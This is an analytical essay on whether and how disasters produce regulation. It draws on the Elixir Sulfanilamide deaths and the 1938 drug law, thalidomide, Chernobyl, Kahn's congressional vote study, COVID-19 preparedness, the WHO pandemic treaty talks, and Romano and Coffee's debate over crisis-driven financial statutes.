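The law in force, passed in 1906, let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, pursue adulterated or mislabelled products once they were on sale. To punish a false claim about a cure, the government had to prove that the claim was fraudulent as well as false. The maker of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes, was tried and acquitted.

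In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's approval for a new law. FDA officials and the department's lawyers did most of the drafting, with Cavers and two other outside lawyers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, introduced the bill on 12 June and later admitted that he had not finished reading it.

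The 1933 bill covered cosmetics and advertising and allowed the government to grade the quality of foods. But it did not require a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, because the drafters were working within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after products reached the shops. Cavers thought that licensing would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would never have accepted it. He also doubted that the science was ready for a comprehensive scheme.

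The bill faced opposition from almost every side. Most makers of food, drugs and cosmetics were small or medium-sized firms, so nearly every member of the House had some in his district. Newspapers and magazines depended on these firms' advertising, and most ignored or attacked the bill. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. FDA officials could not legally spend public money on lobbying, so they assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors".

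Three disputes held up the bill.

- Seizures. The FDA could ask courts in many districts to seize the same product at once, which forced its maker to fight in all of them. Drug companies wanted a limit of one seizure for most mislabelled goods.
- Advertising. The FDA wanted to police it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could do little more than order an advertiser to stop, wanted to keep the job.
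- The courts. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the department's experts on how much poison was safe.

The Senate debated the bill for an hour in May 1934 and passed it a year later, after voting 44 to 29 to restrict seizures. The House passed its own version in June 1936, by 151 to 27 after forty minutes of debate, but gave the FTC sole control of advertising. Copeland then proposed that the FDA control only advertising that affected health. The House rejected this by 190 to 70, and the bill failed. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when the poisonings began that autumn.

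After five years there was still no law, but both chambers had passed some version of the bill, and the argument was mostly about what the law would contain. Cavers writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The industries expected one too. They feared that killing the bill outright would alienate customers and bring on another campaign, so they tried to weaken it.

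### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In the summer of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. No law required a toxicity test and nobody did one, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

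The company sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September. Patients stopped passing urine and died in severe pain after one to three weeks. Soon afterwards, Cavers put the death toll at 73 or more, perhaps over 90. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) gives the later figure of 105, which The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks down into 71 adults and 34 children.

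The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the rest. They went through thousands of order slips and traced the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities had jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made.

The FDA could seize the drug only on a technicality. An "elixir" is by definition an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol, so it was mislabelled. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no authority to recover it if the company had called it a "solution".

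Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, used the episode to press for a new law. He pointed out that other drugs were still killing people. One was dinitrophenol, which had been on the market for several years and had also blinded some users. Those injuries had accumulated without forcing Congress to act, and they were never concentrated in a single month like those of October 1937.

### What the deaths changed

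The bill's text changed in one major respect. In a short session at the end of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate measure that barred anyone from shipping a drug across state lines unless experts generally recognised it as safe or the secretary of agriculture had found that it was "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky offered a fuller version in the House, and a House committee added it to the main bill the following spring. As enacted, the clause required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety and let them begin selling after sixty days unless the government objected. This was a mild form of premarket approval, but the first to cover American medicines in general.

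Cavers holds the deaths "directly responsible" for the new-drug clause, and the drafts support him. None of the versions Congress had considered since 1933 contained the clause, and it addressed exactly what Massengill had failed to do. Cavers adds that the poisonings could quite possibly have happened even if one of the earlier bills had been law. The FDA would have had better grounds for seizing the elixir, but it could still have acted only after people had taken it.

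The deaths may also have gotten the bill through Congress, but this is less certain. According to FDA's *Part II*, an official history, public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* likewise credits a drug crisis with pushing the bill into law. Ballentine claims more modestly that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and that the deaths hastened a stalled bill.

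The chronology in Cavers fits Ballentine's version best. The fight over advertising, which had defeated the bill in 1936, ended for reasons that had little to do with the elixir. In March 1938 Congress passed a separate law that strengthened the FTC and gave it control of food, drug and cosmetic advertising. The FTC's supporters in the House had begun using that measure for this purpose in the summer of 1937, before the first shipment of the elixir. Its passage left Copeland with nothing to defend on advertising and removed the largest obstacle to the bill.

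The fight over the courts, however, grew worse after the poisonings. In April 1938 a House committee added a clause that would have let any of more than eighty district courts suspend a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, replied that his department would rather keep the 1906 law. The House passed the bill with the clause intact on 1 June, more than seven months after the deaths, so a majority of its members were evidently willing to lose the whole bill over the regulation of apples. Negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause, both chambers approved the compromise by 13 June, and Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June.

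The deaths did not prompt the bill, and their clearest effect was on its contents. They probably also brought the final vote forward, perhaps by a year or more, though the settlement over advertising would have improved the bill's chances even without them.

### The "tragedy" story

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin use the term "tragedy narrative" for the belief that disasters produce regulation, and they take their wording of it from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg. In this account, a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, and public anger then drives elected officials to regulate. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that regulation mostly serves the industry it covers. Carpenter and Sin avoid endorsing the tragedy narrative's examples, writing, for instance, that Ralph Nader's work on cars "purportedly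 led" to safety regulation. They are asking for evidence of each step, not denying that disasters have an effect.

The weakest step in the case that disaster caused the 1938 law is the claim that public anger pushed Congress to pass it. The elixir horrified people, and one mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death, but people who don't know a bill exists can't put much pressure on Congress to pass it. Cavers says that even well-informed people knew almost nothing about the bill, and five months after Roosevelt signed it, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it.

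Carpenter offered a different explanation in his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010). According to a review in Asterisk, he argues that the agency and its allies in Congress shaped how people understood the crisis. The poisonings had received limited coverage until a report that the Department of Agriculture helped write drew attention to the death of a young girl. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in Reason, also emphasises how FDA officials worked to exploit opportunities to expand their influence.

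The Asterisk review adds that the FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. If so, its officials left that power out of the bills they drafted. They may have thought it was hopeless to ask for, as Cavers did, until the elixir made it look reasonable. Officials can exploit a disaster only if one happens, so Carpenter's account changes the explanation of how the deaths mattered more than it reduces their importance.

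### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The United States already had a law about dangerous drugs, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used its new-drug clause of 1938 to keep thalidomide off the American market. The thousands of birth defects that thalidomide had caused in Europe and elsewhere are usually given as the reason for the 1962 requirement, even though the problem was the drug's safety rather than whether it worked.

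The explanation is that a bill was already before Congress. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of an anti-inflammatory drug, notes that the high cost of new medicines had drawn legislators to the subject after the Second World War. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee held hearings on drug prices from 1959. His 1961 bill would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs were effective. Part of the argument for requiring this proof was that patients were paying high prices for drugs that did little. Senators removed the patent clause, and by the summer of 1962 the rest of the bill was at risk of failing.

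In July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had held back thalidomide. According to Asterisk, the story came from Kefauver's subcommittee, which leaked it to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October.

Here the disaster mainly improved the bill's chances of passing. The rule on effectiveness came from an inquiry into prices and would not have kept thalidomide from patients. The disaster did shape other parts of the law. Thalidomide's American distributor had given samples to more than a thousand doctors as an experimental drug, and the amendments gave the FDA authority over clinical research. They also ended the rule that let a company start selling a drug if the agency did not respond. Kefauver never got his patent clause back, because a safety scandal gave senators no new reason to vote for cheaper drugs.

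### The consumer finance bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes and enforces rules for mortgages, credit cards and other household loans, began as a proposal by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard. In an essay published in the summer of 2007, she argued that a new federal commission should keep dangerous loans off the market, as an existing one already did for dangerous toasters. The essay appeared more than a year before the panic of September 2008, but after some subprime mortgage lenders had failed.

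The Obama administration sent Congress a version of the plan in 2009, and Congress created the bureau in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The plan changed considerably before it passed. Warren had wanted a commission, but Congress gave the bureau a single director and placed it inside the Federal Reserve. Car dealers obtained an exemption for most of their lending. Legislators also dropped a proposal to require lenders to offer simple standard products alongside more complicated ones.

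These changes were all concessions to banks, dealers and wavering senators, not lessons from the crash. The crisis put financial reform at the top of the agenda, but the 2008 election, which gave the Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in both chambers, also helped the bill a great deal. The bill's text cannot show how much each contributed.

### The Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. No general treaty then required a state to warn its neighbours of such an accident. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others quickly of an accident that could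 spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how states ask for and provide help.

The IAEA had already issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, so the negotiators' main task was to turn recommendations into obligations. The Option Space, a policy newsletter, gives most of the credit to the agency itself. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts, and its staff included lawyers who could draft treaties. Other treaties took longer. The landmine ban, which was unusually quick, took 14 months, and the Law of the Sea convention took nine years. These comparisons are rough, as the newsletter concedes, because the other treaties required more of the states that signed them.

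Governments must have agreed to the Chernobyl conventions quickly in part because the conventions demand little of them. Both cover what a government does after an accident. Neither gives anyone the power to inspect a reactor or shut it down, and the notification treaty reaches only disclosure on the ladder of powers.

### Do disasters make legislators vote for regulation?

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) tried to measure whether disasters change individual votes in the US House of Representatives, which case histories cannot show. He took 380 votes held between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, had identified as important. Fifteen followed one of five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn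 compared how each member voted on those fifteen with how the same member voted on other environmental questions in the same year.

On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side on the fifteen votes that followed disasters. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward the environmental side.

Kahn attributes the drop in pro-environment votes after disasters to the bills themselves. According to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, a UCLA news release on the study, he found that members with strong environmental records typically write the legislation that follows a disaster. They ask for more than usual because they see a chance to get it, and moderates who supported milder measures that year vote no.

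Support for pollution bills can fall even as regulation grows. Suppose a mild bill would win 260 of the House's 435 votes in an ordinary year. After a spill, its sponsors replace it with a much stricter bill, which wins 225. Thirty-five members who would have voted for the mild bill vote against the strict one, so the average member's voting record looks less green even though the House has passed the stricter bill.

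The result depends on only fifteen votes, and the list that Kahn published allows a simple check on them.

| Disaster | Votes in the sample | Won by the environmental side |
|---|---|---|
| Love Canal, 1978 | 3 | 3 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 | 1 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 1 | 1 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 3 | 0 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 4 | 3 |

Environmentalists lost six of the seven votes on nuclear power and won seven of the eight on chemicals and oil. The average may therefore reflect the strength of nuclear power's supporters in Congress as much as a general reaction to disasters. The Bhopal vote, which created a public register of toxic emissions, passed by 212 to 211, so one member could have changed the outcome.

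The selection of votes also matters. The League picked contested questions, many of them amendments, and left out some on which nearly everyone agreed. After Three Mile Island, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend more on training nuclear inspectors. After the Exxon Valdez spill, it passed the oil pollution bill by 375 to 5. Neither vote is among the fifteen, although both are what one would expect if a disaster had united Congress. Because Kahn compares votes within a single year, his results also would not show a disaster's effect if it made members more pro-environment on every question that year.

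The study also does not address bills that would never have reached a vote without a disaster. Kahn himself warns in the news release that the disasters did not reduce regulation. Love Canal led to the largest expansion, which was Superfund, the fund for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The other four disasters led to smaller expansions. Kahn's explanation of the votes is also partly an inference, because he judged how ambitious a bill was from its sponsor's politics, and he had the sponsor's name for only 225 of the 380 bills.

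### What preparation adds and what the disaster adds

Preparation helps mainly by saving time, which matters because, as Kingdon argued, attention soon shifts. Kahn found that news coverage of the kinds of events he studied returned to normal within a couple of years. The food and drug bill took five years, mostly spent finding out who would object and what they would accept. If the campaign had begun with the elixir, the public would probably have lost interest before those arguments were settled. Copeland could propose the new-drug clause within weeks because he and the FDA had been rewriting drug law together since 1933.

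A disaster seems to help most with the part of a bill that deals with the same danger. On 5 May 1938 the Senate passed Copeland's separate new-drug measure without debate, while the House was still preparing to fight over how the main bill treated apples. The poisonings had made it hard to oppose a safety test for drugs, but they had nothing to do with fruit. Thalidomide revived a clause on effectiveness that had little to do with birth defects. But that clause, like the safety test, concerned what a company must prove before it sells a drug, and Kefauver's staff had worked to connect it to thalidomide.

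Bills drafted in advance can also be too weak, because drafters tend to write what they think will pass. The most important clause of the 1938 Act was a narrow form of the licensing that its drafters had left out five years earlier, and Congress accepted it because somebody wrote it quickly enough. People who prepare legislation therefore have reason to draft two versions, one that could pass now and a stronger one for when legislators would accept more.

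## Why the size of a disaster does not predict the size of the response

In the ten events below, listed roughly in order of direct deaths, states did not respond in proportion to the harm. Deadlier disasters did not consistently produce stronger regulators.

| Event | Deaths | New binding powers |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Emergency plans became a condition of a US reactor licence |
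| Exxon Valdez spill, 1989 | None in the grounding | Double hulls and spill response plans for tankers |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 officially from radiation, over 2,000 linked to evacuation | A new regulator in Japan, no new treaty |
| Tylenol poisonings, 1982 | 7 | Tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, later cancers disputed | A duty to notify other states |
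| Sultana explosion, 1865 | Up to 1,800 | None for almost six years |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Almost 3,000 | Federal airport screening, within ten weeks |
| Influenza, 1918–19 | About 675,000 in the United States | No new federal regulator |
| American road deaths to 1965 | About 1.5 million | No federal vehicle standards until 1966 |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Over 7 million reported worldwide | Amended health regulations, and a treaty not yet in force |

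The table is illustrative, not a random sample. Most of the events are famous, several were chosen for their sharp contrast, and anyone could pick ten others in which tolls and responses rise together. The tolls also depend on judgements about which deaths to count. The earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident killed about 18,000 people, while Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation. The table can show that a high death toll is neither necessary nor sufficient for new binding powers, but not how weak the link is on average.

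### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread a cooling fault, and part of a reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to license reactors, so it could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. It paused new licences, required better training for operators and, in 1980, refused to license any plant without an adequate emergency plan for the surrounding area. A presidential inquiry under John Kemeny recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more control.

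In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. It has no legal powers. Its influence comes from its members, who expect another accident at any one company to harm them all.

Birkland argues that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, which is true of Congress but not of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When a field already has a strong regulator, a disaster can change the rules a great deal without creating a new institution, so counting new agencies would miss most of the response to Three Mile Island.

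Responses to the Fukushima disaster varied widely from place to place. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant's backup power supply, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with an independent authority that can make owners upgrade old reactors and can keep a reactor shut until they do.

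Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an action plan within six months of the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it was not binding and relied on states to invite reviews of their plants. Switzerland later proposed amending the main nuclear safety treaty to impose stricter design standards. In 2015 the treaty's parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

Fukushima and Chernobyl both have the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, yet only Chernobyl quickly led to treaties. This is probably mainly because the easier commitments had already been made by 2011. States already had a duty to warn their neighbours, which takes little effort to meet. The binding design standards that remained to be agreed would have required expensive work on existing reactors and allowed foreigners to judge whether that work was good enough.

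### COVID-19 and American preparedness

The COVID-19 pandemic did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it drew at least as much attention as one. DeLeo and colleagues counted quarterly mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with case numbers. An extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter was associated with at least 70% more mentions in Congress, while an extra eight human cases of bird flu was associated with about a third more.

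Legislators were reacting to what bird flu might become, since eight patients cannot have alarmed Congress by themselves. Because cases rose slowly, they had time to revise the liability rules for vaccine makers and the way responses to health emergencies were organised. The COVID-19 estimate also rests on only nine months of data. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat a case count as a measure of political pressure.

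In 2020 the attention led Congress to approve new spending. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws that it passed between March and August, none of which tried to prevent another pandemic. The first gave federal agencies $8.3 billion and became law two days after its introduction. Others paid for tests, sick leave, business loans and death benefits for police officers.

The length of a crisis helps explain why the size of the response does not match the size of the disaster. After a plane crash, the emergency is over before the hearings begin, but during the pandemic, members of Congress had to keep the economy going while the deaths continued. Between March and June 2020, the House met for only three series of votes, all on COVID-19, and members had little of the informal contact through which they usually trade ideas. DeLeo and colleagues expected more reform once the pandemic receded, with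 changes to public health perhaps as large as the reforms that followed September 11.

By late 2026 Congress had not made reforms on that scale, though in 2022 it created a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The Biden White House described the office's tasks as advising the president, coordinating agencies and promoting expertise. Those tasks put the office on the second rung of the ladder of powers.

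The office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. All of them had left by the end of June 2025, Think Global Health reports, although the law requires the administration to maintain the office. It then stood empty for about a year. In early July 2026 the administration appointed a health official, Sara Brenner, to run it and gave a second specialist a biosecurity post at the National Security Council. One former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office as an "army of one". The White House replied that three of its councils were handling preparedness together.

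On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., made Brenner acting head of the FDA, as PBS News' *RFK Jr. names ally and MAHA supporter Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reported. CIDRAP's report on the move, *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post*, names no successor at the pandemic office. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, which is updated periodically, still listed Brenner as the office's director and the post of global health security coordinator as vacant.

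The health department also has a preparedness agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which is older than the pandemic. It manages emergency supplies and supports the development of drugs and vaccines, but it is not a regulator. In October 2026 it was seeking members for two advisory committees, one on biological threats and one on children in disasters, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026).

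Laboratory research came closest to getting new binding rules. In 2025 President Trump halted "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, and gave the White House science office deadlines of up to 180 days to produce new guidelines. About a year later, the guidelines had not appeared. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible for them kept leaving.

### The Pandemic Agreement

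In 2024, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, their existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments created a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help countries carry out their obligations. They took effect in September 2025, though the United States had rejected them.

The more ambitious measure was a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 and which the WHO calls legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. Even then, it would not create an international regulator, because its text denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

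Under the pandemic annex, countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in exchange for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep the material and data. Before using these, a manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

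Some negotiators doubt that such a system would have much leverage over companies, which may be able to get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries, answered that finding data elsewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries share faster when they can see what they get in return. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September 2026 round raised the question of contracts.

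The working group began in July 2025 and missed its first deadline, the assembly of May 2026. That September, one of the treaty's architects warned about the consequences of delay, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. If governments meet it, they will have settled the text more than seven years after the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, compared with five months for the Chernobyl conventions.

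### Explanations and the cases they miss

Speed, the most obvious difference between the events, only partly explains why some drew a weak response. A slow disaster offers no particular day on which to act. Total American road deaths passed one million in December 1951, and Congress still waited almost fifteen years to set national standards for cars. But the Sultana exploded in a single night, and influenza killed about 195,000 Americans in October 1918 alone.

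Those two disasters competed with some of the biggest news in American history. The Sultana exploded the day after soldiers killed John Wilkes Booth, President Lincoln's assassin, and a large Confederate army surrendered. Influenza peaked as the First World War was ending. There is also good statistical evidence that competing news affects governments. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games. The Games have nothing to do with how badly victims need help, so the difference very probably comes from lost news coverage. However, sending relief is easier than creating regulation, and competing news cannot explain the response to COVID-19, which dominated the news for months, or to road deaths, which continued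 for decades, including many weeks with little other news.

When a disaster has an identifiable culprit, legislators have somebody to regulate. For years carmakers and many safety officials blamed crashes on bad drivers. In 1965 Ralph Nader blamed the design of the cars, and General Motors then had to admit that it had hired detectives to investigate him. Congress set up federal vehicle standards in 1966. DeLeo and colleagues describe how the people responsible for an event may instead present it as unforeseeable, so that it looks like bad luck. Governments still dispute whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from animals or from a laboratory, so there is no agreed case for stricter rules for either laboratories or wildlife markets.

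Knowing who was at fault does not reliably predict the response either. Investigators never established who put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area in 1982, yet the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging within six weeks. When the steamboat Sultana exploded in 1865, its boiler had been hastily repaired and army officers had overloaded it. The army convicted one officer but then overturned the verdict, and Congress passed no law for years.

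The Tylenol case suggests that a remedy the law can supply may matter more than a culprit. A regulator can require a sealed bottle or a double hull, and an inspector can check for it. In 1918 doctors did not know that a virus caused influenza, so a new federal agency would have had little to enforce. Governments have to buy much of what would help in the next pandemic, such as spare hospital beds and vaccine factories, which partly explains why Congress passed spending laws. Yet Congress did not require seat belts in the 1950s, when cars with them were already on sale. The law already limited the number of passengers on the Sultana, but enforcement had failed.

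Partisan division explains the later response to COVID-19 more than the response in the first months. The Senate passed the $2 trillion relief law by 96 to 0, but closures, masks and vaccines later divided the parties. When NOTUS asked about the pandemic office in 2026, a White House spokesperson was still criticising "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates" under Biden. A president of the other party can easily empty an office that only advises the president. However, division did not stop the rules from tightening after Three Mile Island, and it does not explain the long inaction on road deaths, which were not mainly a party issue.

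Harm that crosses borders gives governments a shared reason to negotiate, but it does not always give them the same interests. Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe, while most of Fukushima's drifted over the Pacific. COVID-19 crossed more borders than any other event in the table, yet its treaty has taken far longer than the Chernobyl conventions. Countries that expect to supply samples want guaranteed vaccines, while those with large drug companies want quick access to those samples on terms the companies will accept. Germany is a different kind of exception, because it decided to close its reactors after Fukushima even though the accident harmed nobody there.

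### The tragedy of the uncommons

All ten events happened, so none of them shows how societies treat a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. Wiener (2016) examines such catastrophes in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. The title adapts the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have an incentive to take too much and together ruin it. Societies can learn from such losses and agree on limits, but they get little or no chance to learn from very rare catastrophes. Wiener names three reasons why societies neglect these catastrophes.

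People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they worry about plane crashes after seeing one on the news. The unavailability heuristic is the corresponding tendency to treat a danger as unreal when they can recall no example of it.

Mass numbing means that concern does not keep pace with the number of victims. Someone who would give $50 to save one named child will not give $50 million to save a million children, and may give less than $50, because they think of the million only as a number.

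Underdeterrence occurs when the people who create a risk have too little reason to prevent it. A company that might have to pay for an oil spill has a reason to prevent one. But the threat of liability is weak when a catastrophe would cost more than the company owns, and it disappears if no court would be left to hear the case.

These ideas explain only part of the table. Unavailability fits the years before 2020, when few living people could remember 1918, but not the years since, when the White House left its pandemic office empty even though everyone remembered COVID-19. Mass numbing could explain why millions of deaths produced no more regulation than thousands did, but it cannot explain why seven deaths in Chicago changed federal rules faster than 1,800 on the Mississippi. Underdeterrence is the hardest to test here because governments and courts survived all ten events.

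Wiener also argues that the public is often more worried than experts about dangers people have seen, but less worried about rare catastrophes outside anyone's experience, so experts can expect little public pressure to support them on these. He thinks the best reason to act early against such catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience with them, rather than that the risk is uncertain. A country could lose many steamboats and improve its boiler law after each one, but it may not survive a larger catastrophe to learn from it. He adds that precaution also needs careful analysis, because governments can choose the wrong priorities or reduce one catastrophic risk in a way that increases another.

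## How well regulators built in a crisis perform

People can learn from all but the rarest disasters, but they may learn the wrong lesson or write a bad law. The steamboat law of 1838 failed, for example, though the one passed in 1852 probably worked. Critics say that legislators in a crisis act before they know what went wrong, write rules that fit only the last accident, or rearrange offices to look busy. The mine safety law of 1952, written with large explosions in mind, is an example of the second fault.

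### Romano's case against crisis statutes

The most detailed argument on this question comes from financial law. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress passes most major financial statutes in a crisis, when it knows least about the causes. Legislators who want to be re-elected have to act quickly, so they adopt proposals that campaigners have already prepared, often for a different problem. The resulting law contains mistakes, which tend to last because repeal needs the agreement of both chambers and the president. Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She is describing Kingdon's policy window, but has a much lower opinion of the proposals that are adopted.

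Romano's main examples are two American laws. After accounting scandals at several large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 banking law, and she finds that nobody analysed whether it suited companies of every size. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies.

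The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, required agencies to write 400 rules, and within a year they had missed 104 deadlines. The Act did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano places at the centre of the crisis. She contrasts its 848 pages with the 31 of the Federal Reserve Act and the 37 of the Banking Act of 1933. But those laws also followed crises, so the comparison shows only that statutes have grown longer.

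Another of Romano's examples suggests that haste is not the main problem. The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators spent six years negotiating the second accord, with no banking crisis at home to hurry them. Romano thinks the accords still worsened the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks worldwide to hold the same kinds of mortgage assets. She argues that financial markets change too fast for anyone to predict a rule's effects. If so, waiting would improve a law only somewhat, and it matters more that legislators can correct it later, as Collingridge advised for technology.

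Romano therefore recommends a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless Congress passes it again. She suggests five or six years. The law would list the tests it has to meet, such as whether banks have become safer and whether small businesses pay more for credit. A panel of independent experts would apply those tests, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation even if its committees preferred to ignore it.

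In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2024) later tested part of the argument by counting words that impose obligations in federal banking rules. The count grew by an average of 17% in the year after a crisis-driven statute, compared with 3% after other statutes. The comparison covers only 17 laws, six of them crisis-driven. In her data, the count also grew by about 10% a year between 1961 and 1976 without a banking crisis, nearly as fast as around the crises of 1929 and 2008.

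In *Discussion of “Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial*, the economist Trebbi (2024) calls Romano's evidence a step in the right direction but not conclusive. Word counts do not distinguish deregulation from regulation, and a crisis may show regulators problems that only complicated rules can address. Showing that the new rules were bad would require working out what better ones would have looked like, which Romano does not attempt.

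### Coffee's reply

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, John Coffee (2012), a law professor at Columbia University, agrees that crisis laws have flaws but thinks the usual alternative is no law at all. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members have little at stake each. Suppose a rule would cost ten banks $100 million each and save ten million depositors $200 each. The rule is worth making, since it saves $2 billion and costs $1 billion. But every bank will hire lobbyists to stop it, and hardly any depositor will spend a week campaigning for $200. In a crisis, the public is angry enough that an ambitious politician can benefit from organising on the depositors' behalf.

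The public's advantage does not last. After a reform law passes, agencies write hesitant rules, enforcement weakens and Congress eventually cuts the law back, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve." He argues that this process also corrects most mistakes in the law, because industry quickly attacks the provisions that cost too much.

Romano replies that Coffee cannot consistently claim both that lobbying severely weakens good rules and that the process repairs bad ones. But both can happen, since an industry that fights every expensive rule will remove some good ones and some bad ones. Her stronger objection is that investors do have organised allies, because unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers regularly lobby on financial law. Coffee answers that these allies may side with the banks on systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down many others,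 because limits on lending can lead to job losses.

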